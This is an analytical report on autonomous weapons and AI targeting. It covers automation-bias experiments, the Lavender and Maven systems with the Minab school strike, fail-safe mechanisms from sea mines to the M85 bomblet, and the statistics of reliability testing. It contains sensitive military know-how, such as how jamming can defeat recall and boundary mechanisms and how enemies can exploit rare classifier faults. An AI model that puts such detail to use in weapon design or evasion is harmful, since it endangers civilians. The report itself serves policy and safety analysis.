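*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) tested about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, Russia, China, Japan and Sweden. Participants decided whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an adversary's, based on the shape of its wings and tail. After five practice rounds with feedback, they did ten rounds in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had either 10 or 7 seconds. In most rounds they gave an answer, received advice, and could then change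 their answer. The advice came from either an "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst", described as extensively tested or as still in testing, and was randomly correct or incorrect.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. When the advice came from AI, the estimated probability of switching was 20% for people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with a modest amount, and 16% for those with the most. People who had identified every practice aircraft correctly switched 18% of the time after AI advice, compared with over 25% for those who had identified none.

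These figures measure reliance on advice, which is not always a mistake. On average, participants correctly identified 2.65 of the five practice aircraft, or 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Someone who is guessing has little to lose by following an adviser described as extensively tested. The study's evidence that people defer too much to AI is therefore weaker than its evidence that a little knowledge of AI makes them more willing to defer.

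In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The analysis used the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the AI's advice. Across all trials with AI advice, whether the advice was right or wrong, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% and the comparison group in 9.0%. After adjusting for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI, the predicted rate of following the AI when it was wrong was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group.

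Cadets also responded to testing roughly as an army would want a supervisor to. They switched nearly twice as often when the adviser's description mentioned extensive testing, and it made little difference whether the adviser was a human or an algorithm.

The experiment cannot establish that military training caused this difference, because the cadets were not randomly assigned to West Point. They were also much better at the task to begin with, scoring 77% in practice against the comparison group's 52%, and they took the survey three years later. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the cause.

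They also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials and conclude that aversion was far more common than bias. This figure probably overstates distrust. It is based on 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 expected if every easy round with AI advice were counted (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9). The 516 trials therefore seem to include some in which the cadet's first answer already agreed with the AI, so the cadet had no reason to switch.

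For autonomous weapons, the larger gap is that neither experiment tested a veto. Participants received a prompt each time and had to respond, whereas a supervisor with a veto can fail by not noticing a problem. Kahn and colleagues note that their design could not measure errors of omission. Cadets also finished the survey in a median of 12 minutes, which is far too short to show how alert they would be at the end of a day-long watch.

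People may supervise a weapon less carefully as it becomes more reliable. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with systems whose accuracy varied. In a hypothetical example, a weapon picks the wrong target 5% of the time and its supervisor catches 80% of these errors, so 1% of all targets are uncaught mistakes. Engineers then reduce the weapon's error rate to 1%, but the supervisor grows complacent and catches only 20% of errors. Uncaught mistakes fall only to 0.8% of all targets, so the attacks are hardly any safer even though the weapon's error rate is five times lower.

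### AI-recommended targets in Gaza and Iran

Software that only recommends targets is not an autonomous weapon, but its use in recent wars provides evidence about supervision because people had to approve the strikes, sometimes quickly.

In April 2024 the Israeli magazine +972, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that a system called Lavender marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. The officers said they spent about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the person was male. The Israeli military replied that it does not use AI to identify militants, that the system is a database for cross-checking intelligence, and that analysts must examine each target independently.

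Kahn and colleagues think that the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong. They attribute the way Israel used Lavender to the level of confidence that commanders were willing to accept. Their correction is only a footnote based on one later investigation by the Washington Post, so the dispute is not settled. If they are right, longer checks might not have saved many people, because an officer who takes ten minutes over a target will still approve it if the rules accept a high risk of error.

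The United States used its Maven Smart System extensively in the war with Iran that began on 28 February 2026. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, Maven combined radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. It also suggested which unit should strike a target and with what munitions. American and Israeli forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, as O'Connor (2026) reports in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. The first day's rate averages one target every 86 seconds. Many people worked in parallel and could prepare targets beforehand, so this interval was not the time spent on each decision.

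One of the first day's targets was a primary school in the town of Minab. Two Tomahawk missiles killed more than 150 people, at least 123 of them children. American databases listed the site as an Iranian Revolutionary Guard facility, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base since about 2017 and a satellite image from 2018 showed playground markings. An analyst had noted changes in 2019, but in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Maven processed the outdated record and returned the site as a recommended target.

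*Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation. Officials involved in an unreleased Pentagon review told Bloomberg that some staff had relied too much on Maven. Some users expected it to flag outdated or contradictory records, though it is unclear why. The article also reports that work on target lists that had taken hours now took minutes, and that the pace of the attack left less time for further confirmation. US Central Command's team for reducing civilian harm had shrunk from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site.

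Palantir, which makes Maven, replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Pentagon officials stress that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself and that commanders decide on strikes, according to The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul*. Sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* also blamed people. Reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare old and new satellite images had little reason to doubt that the site was military.

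These replies are plausible, but they do not answer the criticism that staff and commanders relied on Maven too much. Human approval was in place at Minab but did not save the school. Approval adds little protection if the approver is shown the same faulty record that the software used and assumes the software has checked it.

The legal duty to verify targets also stayed with people. Torpey reports that a United Nations fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. The mission concluded that the United States had not done everything feasible to verify the target and had acted recklessly. In March, Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had called the use of outdated intelligence a failure to take all feasible precautions. The United States has not accepted responsibility, though the head of Central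 Command testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack.

Militaries have a good argument for such software in principle. The US military said that its AI tools help staff to "sift through vast amounts of data in seconds", as Common Dreams' *Question for Hegseth* (2026) reports, and officers could spend the time saved on checking targets. Kahn and colleagues describe an American unit in which 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the 2003 Iraq war. But an army can also use the time saved to strike more targets, and a smaller staff has fewer people who might notice a playground. Speed seems to have taken priority over checking targets at the start of the Iran war.

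Little evidence from earlier wars shows that AI targeting software spares civilians. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, examined early American use of AI in targeting in Somalia and found increased civilian harm and no evidence that AI had reduced it. The increase alone does not show that AI was the cause, since the campaign may have changed in other ways.

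### What training and interface design can improve

Governments have recognised automation bias as a problem. The CCW expert group's May 2025 draft called for measures to "detect, correct or mitigate" it. Evidence about which measures work comes mostly from outside the military.

A 2025 review of research on automation bias by Romeo and Conti, cited by Kahn and colleagues, found that the most effective designs make users think critically about an output and verify it independently. Explanations of the output that are simplistic or hard to follow may increase misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI. A weapon's display that justifies each target with a reassuring sentence could therefore be worse than one that shows the supervisor a recent image and prompts them to identify what is in it.

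In both aircraft experiments, participants gave their own answer before they saw the advice. This probably made them less likely to accept wrong advice, and a targeting display could likewise withhold its advice until the operator has answered. But this takes time, so it suits approving a few planned strikes much better than supervising a dozen weapons with 10 seconds per decision.

Drawing on the Patriot shootdowns, Hawley recommends that crews practise on difficult and ambiguous cases, learn from experience under what conditions the system is reliable, and expect it to be wrong sometimes. After 2003 the Army added oversight of engagement decisions, included incidents like the two shootdowns in its training, and taught crews to question the system's classifications. By 2017, however, it had not lengthened the training substantially, and soldiers still moved to other jobs before they became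 proficient. Similar mistakes still occurred in operational tests, particularly when events departed from the script. Simulators can help, but the rare situations in which a supervisor matters most are hard to simulate.

After Minab, Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to Maven. The software can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is in civilian use. A person familiar with the work told Bloomberg that the new functions had already caught some anomalies, but nobody has published how many they miss. Staff who once wrongly assumed that Maven would flag outdated records now have better reason to expect this, and may look less closely at targets it has not flagged.

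## Fail-safe mechanisms: recall, shutdown and self-destruction

A supervisor who notices that a weapon is about to hit civilians can save them only if the weapon can still be stopped. The weapon therefore needs a fail-safe mechanism, which makes it harmless or stops its attack when it malfunctions, loses contact or leaves its operating limits. Some mechanisms require a human command, while others act automatically.

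### The duty to stop an attack

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I obliges an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack that proves unlawful, but it does not mention shutdown mechanisms. Armies have long used weapons that nobody can stop after launch, such as artillery shells, and the law does not prohibit weapons merely because they cannot be stopped. The ICRC's 2005 study of customary law words the duty as doing "everything feasible" to cancel or suspend an attack, and neither is feasible once a shell has been fired.

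A shell usually lands within a minute or two, but a munition that searches for six hours gives the attacker time to learn something new, and the duty to cancel an attack means little if the attacker cannot stop the weapon. Attackers must also take feasible precautions when choosing their weapons, and technology changes what is feasible. Early Tomahawk cruise missiles flew to their targets without further instructions, but versions in service since 2004 can receive a new target in flight over a satellite link. An army that had both would find it hard to justify sending the older version towards a street where civilians come and go. The duty to cancel therefore does not ban weapons without a stop mechanism, but leaving one out becomes harder to defend the longer the weapon stays active and the cheaper the mechanism is.

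The duty also depends on someone learning that the attack has become unlawful. According to the United Nations transcript, Singapore's delegate told the CCW expert group on 1 September 2026 that operators can keep a weapon within set limits but cannot control sudden changes in the weather or the enemy's actions. A stop command helps with such changes only if someone notices them. An automatic mechanism works without an observer, but it responds only to the few conditions its designers anticipated.

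### What each mechanism does

Amended Protocol II, the CCW's rules on mines and booby-traps, defines three fail-safe mechanisms. The ICRC's *Convention on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Certain Conventional Weapons* (2005) reprints the text. A self-destruction mechanism automatically destroys the munition. A self-neutralisation mechanism automatically makes it inoperable, and self-deactivation does the same by irreversibly exhausting a component the munition needs, such as a battery.

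| Mechanism | What triggers it | State it leaves the weapon in | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote deactivation or recall | A command from an operator | Intact, and either shut down, holding fire or on its way back | The link is down, the command comes too late, or nobody sees a reason to send it |
| Self-destruction | A timer, a missed target or a breach of the operating limits | Destroyed by its own explosion | Damage disables the fuze, or the explosion happens near people |
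| Self-neutralisation | The same kinds of event | Inoperable, with its explosive still inside | A part jams, or someone later handles the explosive |
| Self-deactivation | An essential component runs out | Inoperable, with its explosive still inside | The component lasts longer than planned |
| Geographic cut-off | Position data showing that the weapon has crossed a boundary | Whatever the designers chose, such as holding fire or turning back | The position data is wrong |
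| Time cut-off | A clock | Whatever the designers chose | The clock resets after a power fault, or the danger arises before time is up |
| Independent monitor | A separate device that detects the breach of a simple rule | Under the monitor's control, usually holding fire or shut down | The monitor shares a faulty sensor or power supply with the main software |

A geographic or time limit determines only when a weapon stops. Its designers must also decide what it does next, and the best choice for an aircraft over the sea may be a bad one over a town.

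An inoperable weapon may still be dangerous. *M85* (King, Dullum and Østern, 2007), a study of a cluster munition, examined tests on bomblets that had never armed, which showed that forces similar to rough handling or transport could arm them and then set them off. A farmer who picks up a neutralised munition may therefore still be killed. Self-destruction removes the explosive, but the weapon blows up wherever it happens to be. Armies have their own reason to prefer self-destruction, since an enemy can collect and study a weapon that has only shut down.

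Torpedoes show why a monitor should be independent of the system it monitors. In October 1944 a torpedo fired by the American submarine USS Tang circled back and sank it. Many later torpedoes carry a device that shuts them down if they turn too far towards the vessel that fired them. This device would be of little use if it relied on the steering gear that had failed.

A monitor with its own clock, sensors and means of blocking an autonomous weapon from firing could enforce limits on elapsed time, position and the number of attacks. Engineers can verify these simple limits far more thoroughly than they can verify the weapon's image classifier. However, such a monitor could detect only that an aircraft has left its assigned area, not that the lorry below is carrying civilian goods. To judge targets, it would need its own classifier, and if engineers trained both classifiers on the same images,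 both might make the same mistake.

### Sea mines, torpedoes and land mines

States have regulated fail-safe mechanisms for more than a century, starting with mines. In the September debate, China's delegate pointed out that passively activated weapons have existed since the First World War, and that their operators cannot determine in advance when the weapons will engage. Sea mines of this kind are older, and many broke loose during the Russo-Japanese War of 1904–05. China's delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1907 reported that these mines had killed 500 to 600 Chinese civilians.

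The conference adopted Hague Convention VIII, whose first article contains three rules:

- Unanchored contact mines must become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of the person who laid them.
- Anchored contact mines must become harmless as soon as they break loose from their moorings.
- Torpedoes must become harmless when they have missed their target.

The rule for unanchored mines is the closest precedent for an autonomous weapon that loses its radio link, because it requires a mine to become harmless within an hour after human control ends. The convention does not specify how reliably this must happen. It also set no deadline for states that did not yet have suitable mines, requiring only that they convert their old ones "as soon as possible".

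Amended Protocol II does set figures. States adopted it in 1996, and it entered into force on 3 December 1998. It has 107 parties, according to the United Nations' *Protocol on Prohibitions or Restrictions on the Use of Mines, Booby-Traps*. The parties include the United States, Russia, China and India, none of which has joined the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines.

At most 10% of activated anti-personnel mines scattered by artillery or aircraft may fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine must also have a backup self-deactivation feature, so that at most 1 in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days. The same limits cover anti-personnel mines laid by hand, unless soldiers monitor the area and a fence or similar barrier keeps civilians out. The protocol allowed states to postpone these requirements for up to nine years for mines they had already produced. For scattered anti-vehicle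 mines, it requires such mechanisms only "to the extent feasible" and sets no figures.

Up to 100 of every 1,000 scattered anti-personnel mines may still be live after the first month, until their batteries run out. States accepted that risk for a weapon that stays where it lands. A 30-day limit would be useless for an aircraft that searches for targets for six hours. Even a 10% failure rate at the end of the patrol would mean one aircraft in ten kept searching for targets until it ran out of fuel or ammunition.

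### Why two mechanisms may fail together

The limit of 1 in 1,000 looks easy to reach with a backup. Suppose an army scatters 1,000 mines and 10% of them, or 100, fail to self-destruct. If the backup fails 1% of the time, independently of the self-destruct mechanism, an average of one of the 100 stays live, which just meets the limit.

Now suppose that 5% of the self-destruct failures have a cause that also disables the backup, such as a crushed casing. Five of the 100 mines that fail to self-destruct then stay live. The backup also fails by itself in 1% of the other 95, which adds 0.95 on average. In total, about 6 mines in 1,000 stay live, which is six times the limit.

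The share of mines that stays live is s × [c + (1 − c) × b], where s is the share that fails to self-destruct, c is the share of those failures that also disable the backup, and b is the backup's own failure rate. In the example, this is 0.1 × [0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01] = 0.00595.

Even a perfect backup would leave five live mines, so the designers would have to either make the shared causes of failure much rarer or cut the self-destruct failure rate from 10% to about 1.7%.

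Jamming can be a shared cause of this kind for autonomous weapons. An aircraft might have both a radio recall and a boundary that relies on satellite navigation. If each failed 10% of the time for unrelated reasons, both would fail together only 1% of the time. But an enemy that jams the radio may well jam satellite signals too, so both mechanisms could fail in the conditions the army installed them for. A clock that stops the aircraft after a set time, or a counter that stops it after two attacks, is a much better backup because it needs neither signal.

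### The M85 in Lebanon

The best-documented case of a fail-safe mechanism that performed worse than expected in war is that of the M85, an Israeli bomblet. An artillery shell releases 49 M85s, which fall on the area below, so they are not autonomous weapons. Each is designed to explode on impact, and if it does not, a slow-burning delay fuze should destroy it soon afterwards. Experts had praised the M85 as one of the most reliable bomblets in existence, as Human Rights Watch notes, and its makers and several of the states that owned it claimed a failure rate below 1%.

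The first doubts came from Iraq in 2003, where British artillery fired 102,802 M85s. Commanders assumed that 0.74% would fail, which would have left about 760 unexploded. Knut Furunes, a Norwegian bomb-disposal expert who worked there, recalled usually finding two or three duds per shell, and sometimes four. That would mean 4–8% failed, leaving 4,000 to 8,000 duds. Nobody had kept systematic records, so these figures are only indicative.

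Israel's 2006 war with Hezbollah in southern Lebanon provided better evidence. King and colleagues confirmed 19 sites where Israeli forces had used the M85 and examined six in detail. A team cleared four of the six, on the surface and below ground. At three sites the evidence was good enough to calculate failure rates, which were at least 9.6%, 11.5% and 12.2%. At the other three, the researchers could conclude only that the rate was well above 1%.

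They also left out shells that had failed to open properly, which removed 43 duds from the count at one site. Conditions also favoured the weapon, since the bomblets dated from 1990, the gun crews were professional and under little stress, and most of the ground was hard.

The study's researchers learned of sites only because someone had found unexploded bomblets there. This could exaggerate the failure rate, but probably not by enough to explain the result. If the true rate were 1% and failures occurred at random, 61% of shells (0.99^49) would leave no duds. The other 39% would leave an average of 0.49 / 0.39, or about 1.3 duds each, which is 2.6% of their 49 bomblets. Looking only at contaminated sites would therefore raise the apparent rate to 2.6%, far short of 10%. The distortion could be larger if most failures came from a few bad batches of shells. King and colleagues also did not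 present 10% as an average for every M85 fired in Lebanon.

The impact fuze and the self-destruct fuze often failed for the same reason. Some bomblets were damaged as they left the shell, others by excessive spin, collisions or fragments from a nearby explosion. If this happened before a bomblet armed itself, neither fuze could work. Tests had revealed little of this because they took place on hard ground, where the impact fuze usually worked and the self-destruct fuze was rarely needed.

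The M85 still failed less often than the older American bomblets that Israel used in the same war. The mine action centre in southern Lebanon considered 25% a realistic failure rate for all the bomblets combined. King and colleagues could not tell how much of the M85's advantage came from its self-destruct fuze and how much from better design and manufacture. Human Rights Watch reported that by January 2008 the centre had counted 192 civilian casualties, including 20 deaths, from unexploded bomblets of all types.

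Field reports of failure rates also exceed manufacturers' claims for bomblets other than the M85. The Congressional Research Service's *Cluster Munitions* (2014) found that some manufacturers claimed failure rates of 2–5%, while mine clearance specialists frequently reported 10–30%. Norwegian People's Aid, the mine-clearance charity that published the M85 study, rejects the claim that any bomblet can achieve a 1% failure rate in combat. Its *Notice of Re-release* adds that complex self-destruct mechanisms can make the remaining duds less predictable for clearance workers.

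The number of munitions used also matters. A full salvo from one American-designed rocket launcher releases 7,728 bomblets, so even a 1% failure rate would leave about 77 duds. Cheap autonomous munitions would also leave many duds, even at a low failure rate, if an army launched them by the thousand.

The states that negotiated the 2008 Convention on Cluster Munitions required more than a self-destruct fuze. The convention exempts a munition with explosive bomblets only if it contains fewer than ten of them and each one weighs more than four kilograms, is designed to detect and engage a single target, and has both an electronic self-destruction mechanism and an electronic self-deactivating feature. Munitions that meet these conditions typically use sensors to search for a vehicle below them, which makes them closely related to autonomous weapons.

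The M85 is a poor guide to the failure rates of larger weapons. It weighs about 300 grams and has to survive being fired from a gun, whereas an uncrewed aircraft has room for separate power supplies and can check its own systems before take-off. But designers would still have to show that no single fault or hit could disable both the aircraft's main controls and the mechanism meant to stop it.

### When the link is lost

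Designers of any weapon with a communications link must decide what it does if the link breaks. It can continue its attack, circle while it tries to reconnect, fly home, shut down or destroy itself. Under American policy, a weapon that cannot keep to its limits must stop or seek an operator's input, so if it has also lost its link, it must stop.

A drone designed to fly home when it loses contact may fail to do so. In August 2010 an unarmed US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost contact with its operators in Maryland and flew into restricted airspace near Washington. The Navy blamed a software fault that had kept the drone from following its programmed return route. Operators regained control through another ground station, which would not have been possible if an enemy had been jamming the signal.

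One way to preserve human control is to require a repeated signal for the weapon to keep attacking. Suppose an aircraft may attack for only 30 minutes after the latest signal, and its base sends one every ten minutes. If the link breaks, the aircraft stops attacking 20 to 30 minutes later. Reducing the permitted time to 12 minutes would cut this delay to 2 to 12 minutes, but then a single missed signal would interrupt the attack. This resembles the 1907 rule that drifting mines must become harmless within an hour after control over them is lost.

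The military objection to requiring weapons to abort when they lose contact is that an enemy could protect its radars by jamming the signal for long enough. Armies want autonomous weapons largely because they keep working when communications are jammed. A weapon built to work without communications cannot be open to recall at every moment. If it continues after losing contact, only the limits the commander set before launch protect people who then enter the area.

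A working link brings a different risk, because an enemy may learn to use it. Forged stop commands could disable a city's air defences just before an attack, and a forged command that changed a weapon's target would be worse. Designers can limit the harm by allowing remote commands only to stop the weapon. They can also make the weapon check that each command is genuine, but strict checks may cause it to reject a real one. The Patriot battery that shot down a British Tornado in 2003 had not loaded the codes for one identification mode. A similar lapse with command codes could leave operators unable to stop their own weapon.

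Stopping a weapon can also kill people. If a ship's defence gun shuts down while a missile is approaching, the crew may die. If an aircraft destroys itself over a market, the debris falls on the shoppers. If it loses power instead, it may crash there with its explosives on board. The version of Phalanx that protects land bases fires shells that destroy themselves in the air when they miss, because intact shells would land in the surrounding area and do more damage than the falling fragments.

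The safest way to stop a weapon therefore depends on where it is. A crew guiding a bomb with a laser can sometimes move the beam at the last moment so that the bomb lands in an empty field. An autonomous aircraft could likewise fly to an empty place before destroying itself, provided a planner has chosen one and the aircraft can still find it.

### What "and/or" would allow

The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS says states should ensure that autonomous weapons "can be deactivated in a timely manner and/or incorporate" mechanisms for self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralisation. A state could therefore comply in three ways:

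- It could give the weapon only a remote off switch. If jamming cut the link, nothing would stop the attack.
- It could fit only an automatic mechanism, such as a six-hour timer. An officer who saw refugees arrive after two hours could do nothing about it.
- It could provide both, so that the timer would still limit the attack if the off switch failed.

The word "timely" applies only to deactivation. The draft sets no time limit or maximum failure rate for automatic mechanisms, and it does not define "self-deactivation". Under the definition in Amended Protocol II, a munition with a single-use battery would arguably qualify merely because its battery eventually runs out, so a state could comply without adding any safety feature.

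A flexible rule makes some sense because autonomous weapons differ. A gun bolted to a ship's deck has a crew beside it, so it does not need a self-destruct charge. A mine on the seabed may be out of reach of radio commands, so an automatic mechanism suits it better. Requiring both shutdown on command and an automatic mechanism in every weapon would be wasteful and occasionally dangerous.

But the draft does not tie the choice to these differences. Amended Protocol II offers a better model. It allows hand-laid mines without self-destruct mechanisms only while soldiers monitor the area and keep civilians out. A comparable rule for autonomous weapons would let a state rely on a human stop command only while the link to the weapon works, and would require an automatic mechanism to take over soon after the link breaks. Weapons that never have a link would need automatic limits short enough that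 the commander's assessment remains valid.

In September 2026 the debate was mainly about keeping what the draft already contained. Human Rights Watch listed the ability to "deactivate or neutralize" a weapon among the points states should retain. In August the ICRC had urged states to keep all the detail in the measures on human judgement and control. Neither organization proposed a maximum failure rate.

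States could still add a reliability figure. In November they agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", though its legal status remains unsettled, as Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. A figure would give states a definite standard to meet, as it did for scattered mines. It would also require a credible way to check compliance. King and colleagues thought none existed for cluster munitions in 2007, because the usual tests made bomblets look far more reliable than they proved in war.

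## What testing can and cannot show about a weapon's reliability

A test can mislead if it does not resemble the battlefield. M85 bomblets, for example, performed well on hard test ranges and badly in Lebanon. Autonomous weapons are harder to test than bomblets because testers also have to check how the weapon chooses its targets. The operator of an ordinary weapon can hold fire if a bus pulls up beside the target. According to the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), removing that operator shifts responsibility for safety from the user to the designer, developer and tester.

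### From a requirement to a weapon in service

Testing starts with a measurable requirement. "The weapon must distinguish military from civilian vehicles" is too vague. A measurable version might state that in daytime traffic of a given mix, from up to 1 kilometre away, the weapon must flag at least 95% of rocket launchers and at most 0.05% of civilian vehicles. Writing this down makes officials decide which errors matter before they see any results, and it exposes disagreements about what the weapon is for. The guidebook's list of common problems with autonomous systems includes requirements that are too broad, too narrow, subjective or untestable.

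Engineers then test the components separately. They can run a classifier on a huge number of labelled images overnight, and if it fails, they know that the camera and navigation did not cause the failure. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers operational tests of AI-enabled and autonomous systems, requires test data that the developers never see and that includes examples unlike the training data. Developers who saw the test data could adjust the software until it passed, perhaps without meaning to, and it would be no better at recognising new vehicles. But component tests cannot show how the parts work together. A classifier that does well on a large computer may also behave differently after engineers compress it to fit inside a munition.

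Simulation is most useful for rare or dangerous scenes. A simulator can produce 10,000 variations of refugees walking past a live weapon, which would be too dangerous to stage with real people. It can also rerun a scene with only one change, such as a lower sun, which helps engineers find the cause of an error. Field trials can rarely do this because wind, light and traffic differ from one run to the next.

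A simulation contains only what its makers thought to include. If all its lorries are clean, 10,000 successful runs don't show how the weapon handles lorries covered in mud. Engineers call such differences between simulation and reality the "reality gap". The guidebook treats simulation as a complement to live testing, not a replacement, and recommends checking simulated results against physical tests. For example, testers can recreate past field trials in the simulator and see whether the weapon makes the same mistakes. Simulators can often run faster than real time, but this doesn't help if the weapon's software works properly only at normal speed.

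The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS calls for testing and evaluation "including realistic simulations of their use in operational environments". A state could cite this wording to justify relying mostly on simulation. In August 2026 the ICRC described a later draft as covering tests in "realistic and variable operational environments", which better supports field trials.

Field trials reveal physical effects that nobody modelled. Vibration blurs the image, dust settles on the lens, and the complete weapon has to work despite both while flying. But every trial needs a test range, a crew and real vehicles, so armies can afford few of them. The same few vehicles tend to be used repeatedly, driven by people who know the plan.

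The closest substitute for war is a trial in which ordinary soldiers use the weapon against an opposing team. A tired lieutenant with two weeks' training may use it in situations that engineers demonstrating their own product would know to avoid. The opposing team should be free to change its tactics once it sees what the weapon attacks. The Pentagon's manual requires testing against attempts to deceive the software and corrupt its data. Patriot crews made many of their mistakes in operational tests when events departed from the script, so a trial that follows its script closely may miss important mistakes. Even an opposing team that is free to change its tactics comes from the same army and may not think of what a real enemy would try.

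Each software change requires new tests, because an update that fixes one error can introduce another. Even retraining a model on the same data can produce a different model. The manual requires programmes to set criteria for retesting weapons in service and to monitor whether battlefield data starts to differ from the test data. Running old recordings through new software takes little effort, but the recordings become less useful as an independent check once developers learn which ones the software got wrong. An army that updated a drone every two weeks and tested each version on 6,000 new encounters would need 156,000 encounters a year.

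If a weapon keeps learning during missions, its behavior can change without any update. The guidebook calls test results for such systems a "snapshot" and gives the example of a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches, learns to avoid brown surfaces, and might then avoid brown ground that is safe. The manual does not yet cover reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, or generative AI, because test procedures for them are not mature.

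### How many trials are enough

If a weapon wrongly flags a share p of civilian vehicles, and each encounter is independent of the others, the probability of n encounters without an error is (1 − p)^n. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper from 1993, use the same formula for software failures. To reach 95% confidence, testers find the error rate at which an error-free run would happen only 5% of the time:

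(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

Conversely, if n independent trials show no error, the true error rate lies below about 3/n with 95% confidence.

In the original vehicle example, 95% of the weapon's flags were right only if its false alarm rate was about 0.05%. Showing that the rate is below this figure takes 3 / 0.0005 = 6,000 encounters with civilian vehicles and no errors. If one error occurs, the number rises to about 9,500, because the probability of at most one error must now be 5%:

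(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n − 1) = 0.05

The table gives approximate numbers for three false alarm rates used earlier.

| Errors in the test | Encounters to show a rate below 2% | Encounters to show a rate below 0.5% | Encounters to show a rate below 0.05% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 600 | 6,000 |
| 1 | 240 | 950 | 9,500 |
| 2 | 310 | 1,260 | 12,600 |

A pass at 95% confidence means that a weapon with a false alarm rate of 0.05% or more would pass the test at most 5% of the time. It does not mean that the weapon has a 95% chance of meeting the requirement.

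A good weapon can also fail the test. One with a true error rate of 0.01%, a fifth of the permitted rate, would make 0.6 errors on average in 6,000 encounters, so it would pass a test that allows no errors only 55% of the time (e^−0.6). It would pass a test that allows one error in 9,500 encounters 75% of the time. The longer test is therefore fairer to the manufacturer, and bad weapons are no more likely to pass it. But testers must choose the plan beforehand. If they start with 6,000 encounters and extend the test to 9,500 whenever one error occurs, a weapon with an error rate of exactly 0.05% passes nearly 8% of the time.

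The overall rate is also a poor guide to how the weapon performs on uncommon vehicles. If one civilian vehicle in 500 is an ambulance, 6,000 encounters will include about 12 of them. Even if the weapon spared all 12, it could wrongly flag up to 22% of ambulances, because a weapon with that error rate would have about a 5% chance of sparing all 12 (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). A requirement meant to protect ambulances therefore needs a separate error rate for them, tested separately.

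A weapon that wrongly flags 0.05% of the civilian vehicles it encounters could still attack many of them in a long war. If it attacked everything it flagged, it would hit about 500 civilian vehicles in a million such encounters.

### Why 6,000 trials may count for far fewer

The calculation assumes that each encounter provides new information. If 60 vehicles each drive past the weapon 100 times, and the classifier always makes the same decision about a given vehicle, the test has only 60 independent results. Even if it recorded no errors, it would show only that the error rate is below about 5%.

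In practice, the light and angle change between passes, so repeated passes add some information. A common approximation divides the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of passes per vehicle and r is the correlation between their results. With 100 passes per vehicle and a correlation of only 0.1, 6,000 encounters are equivalent to about 550 independent ones. The upper limit on the false alarm rate is then about 0.5%, ten times the requirement. Borrowing more vehicles would help much more than adding passes.

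Independent trials may still not represent the war zone. If one in 20 civilian vehicles there is of a kind missing from the test, and the weapon wrongly flags 10% of these and none of the others, its real false alarm rate is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.5%. With 10 military and 990 civilian vehicles in the area, about two thirds of its flags would be correct instead of the expected 95%, even though it made no errors in the test.

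An enemy makes the problem worse by choosing what the weapon's sensors detect. A fault that appears in one scene in 10,000 barely affects the average error rate in testing, but an enemy who discovers it can recreate that scene every day. The army then no longer knows the weapon's error rate until it collects new recordings and tests again.

### Very high reliability is beyond testing

Some software needs a much lower failure rate than one in 2,000. Butler and Finelli consider a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission, a standard like that for aircraft controls. At that rate, one copy would run for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.1 million years, before failing. Testers running 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of about 114 years to see the first failure.

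Finding and fixing faults does not avoid this problem. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from the improvement seen in six programs as their faults were fixed. They estimated that finding the last fault that had to be fixed to reach a low enough failure rate would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate the chance that software will keep working when the only evidence is a period without failures. If it has run for t₀ hours without failing, the probability that it will run for another t hours without failing is t₀ / (t₀ + t), so it has only an even chance of lasting as long again. After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of completing a six-hour patrol without one is 1,000 / 1,006, or 99.4%. The chance of completing 500 such patrols (3,000 hours)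 without a failure is 1,000 / 4,000, or 25%.

Testing yields less the longer it continues. In data from a command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units after 40 failures and 1,054 units after 130. The estimate had grown 3.6 times, while total testing time had grown nearly twelvefold. Testers fix the most frequent faults first, and the rest take longer to find. Each repair may also introduce a new fault, so testers cannot assume that the latest version is the best.

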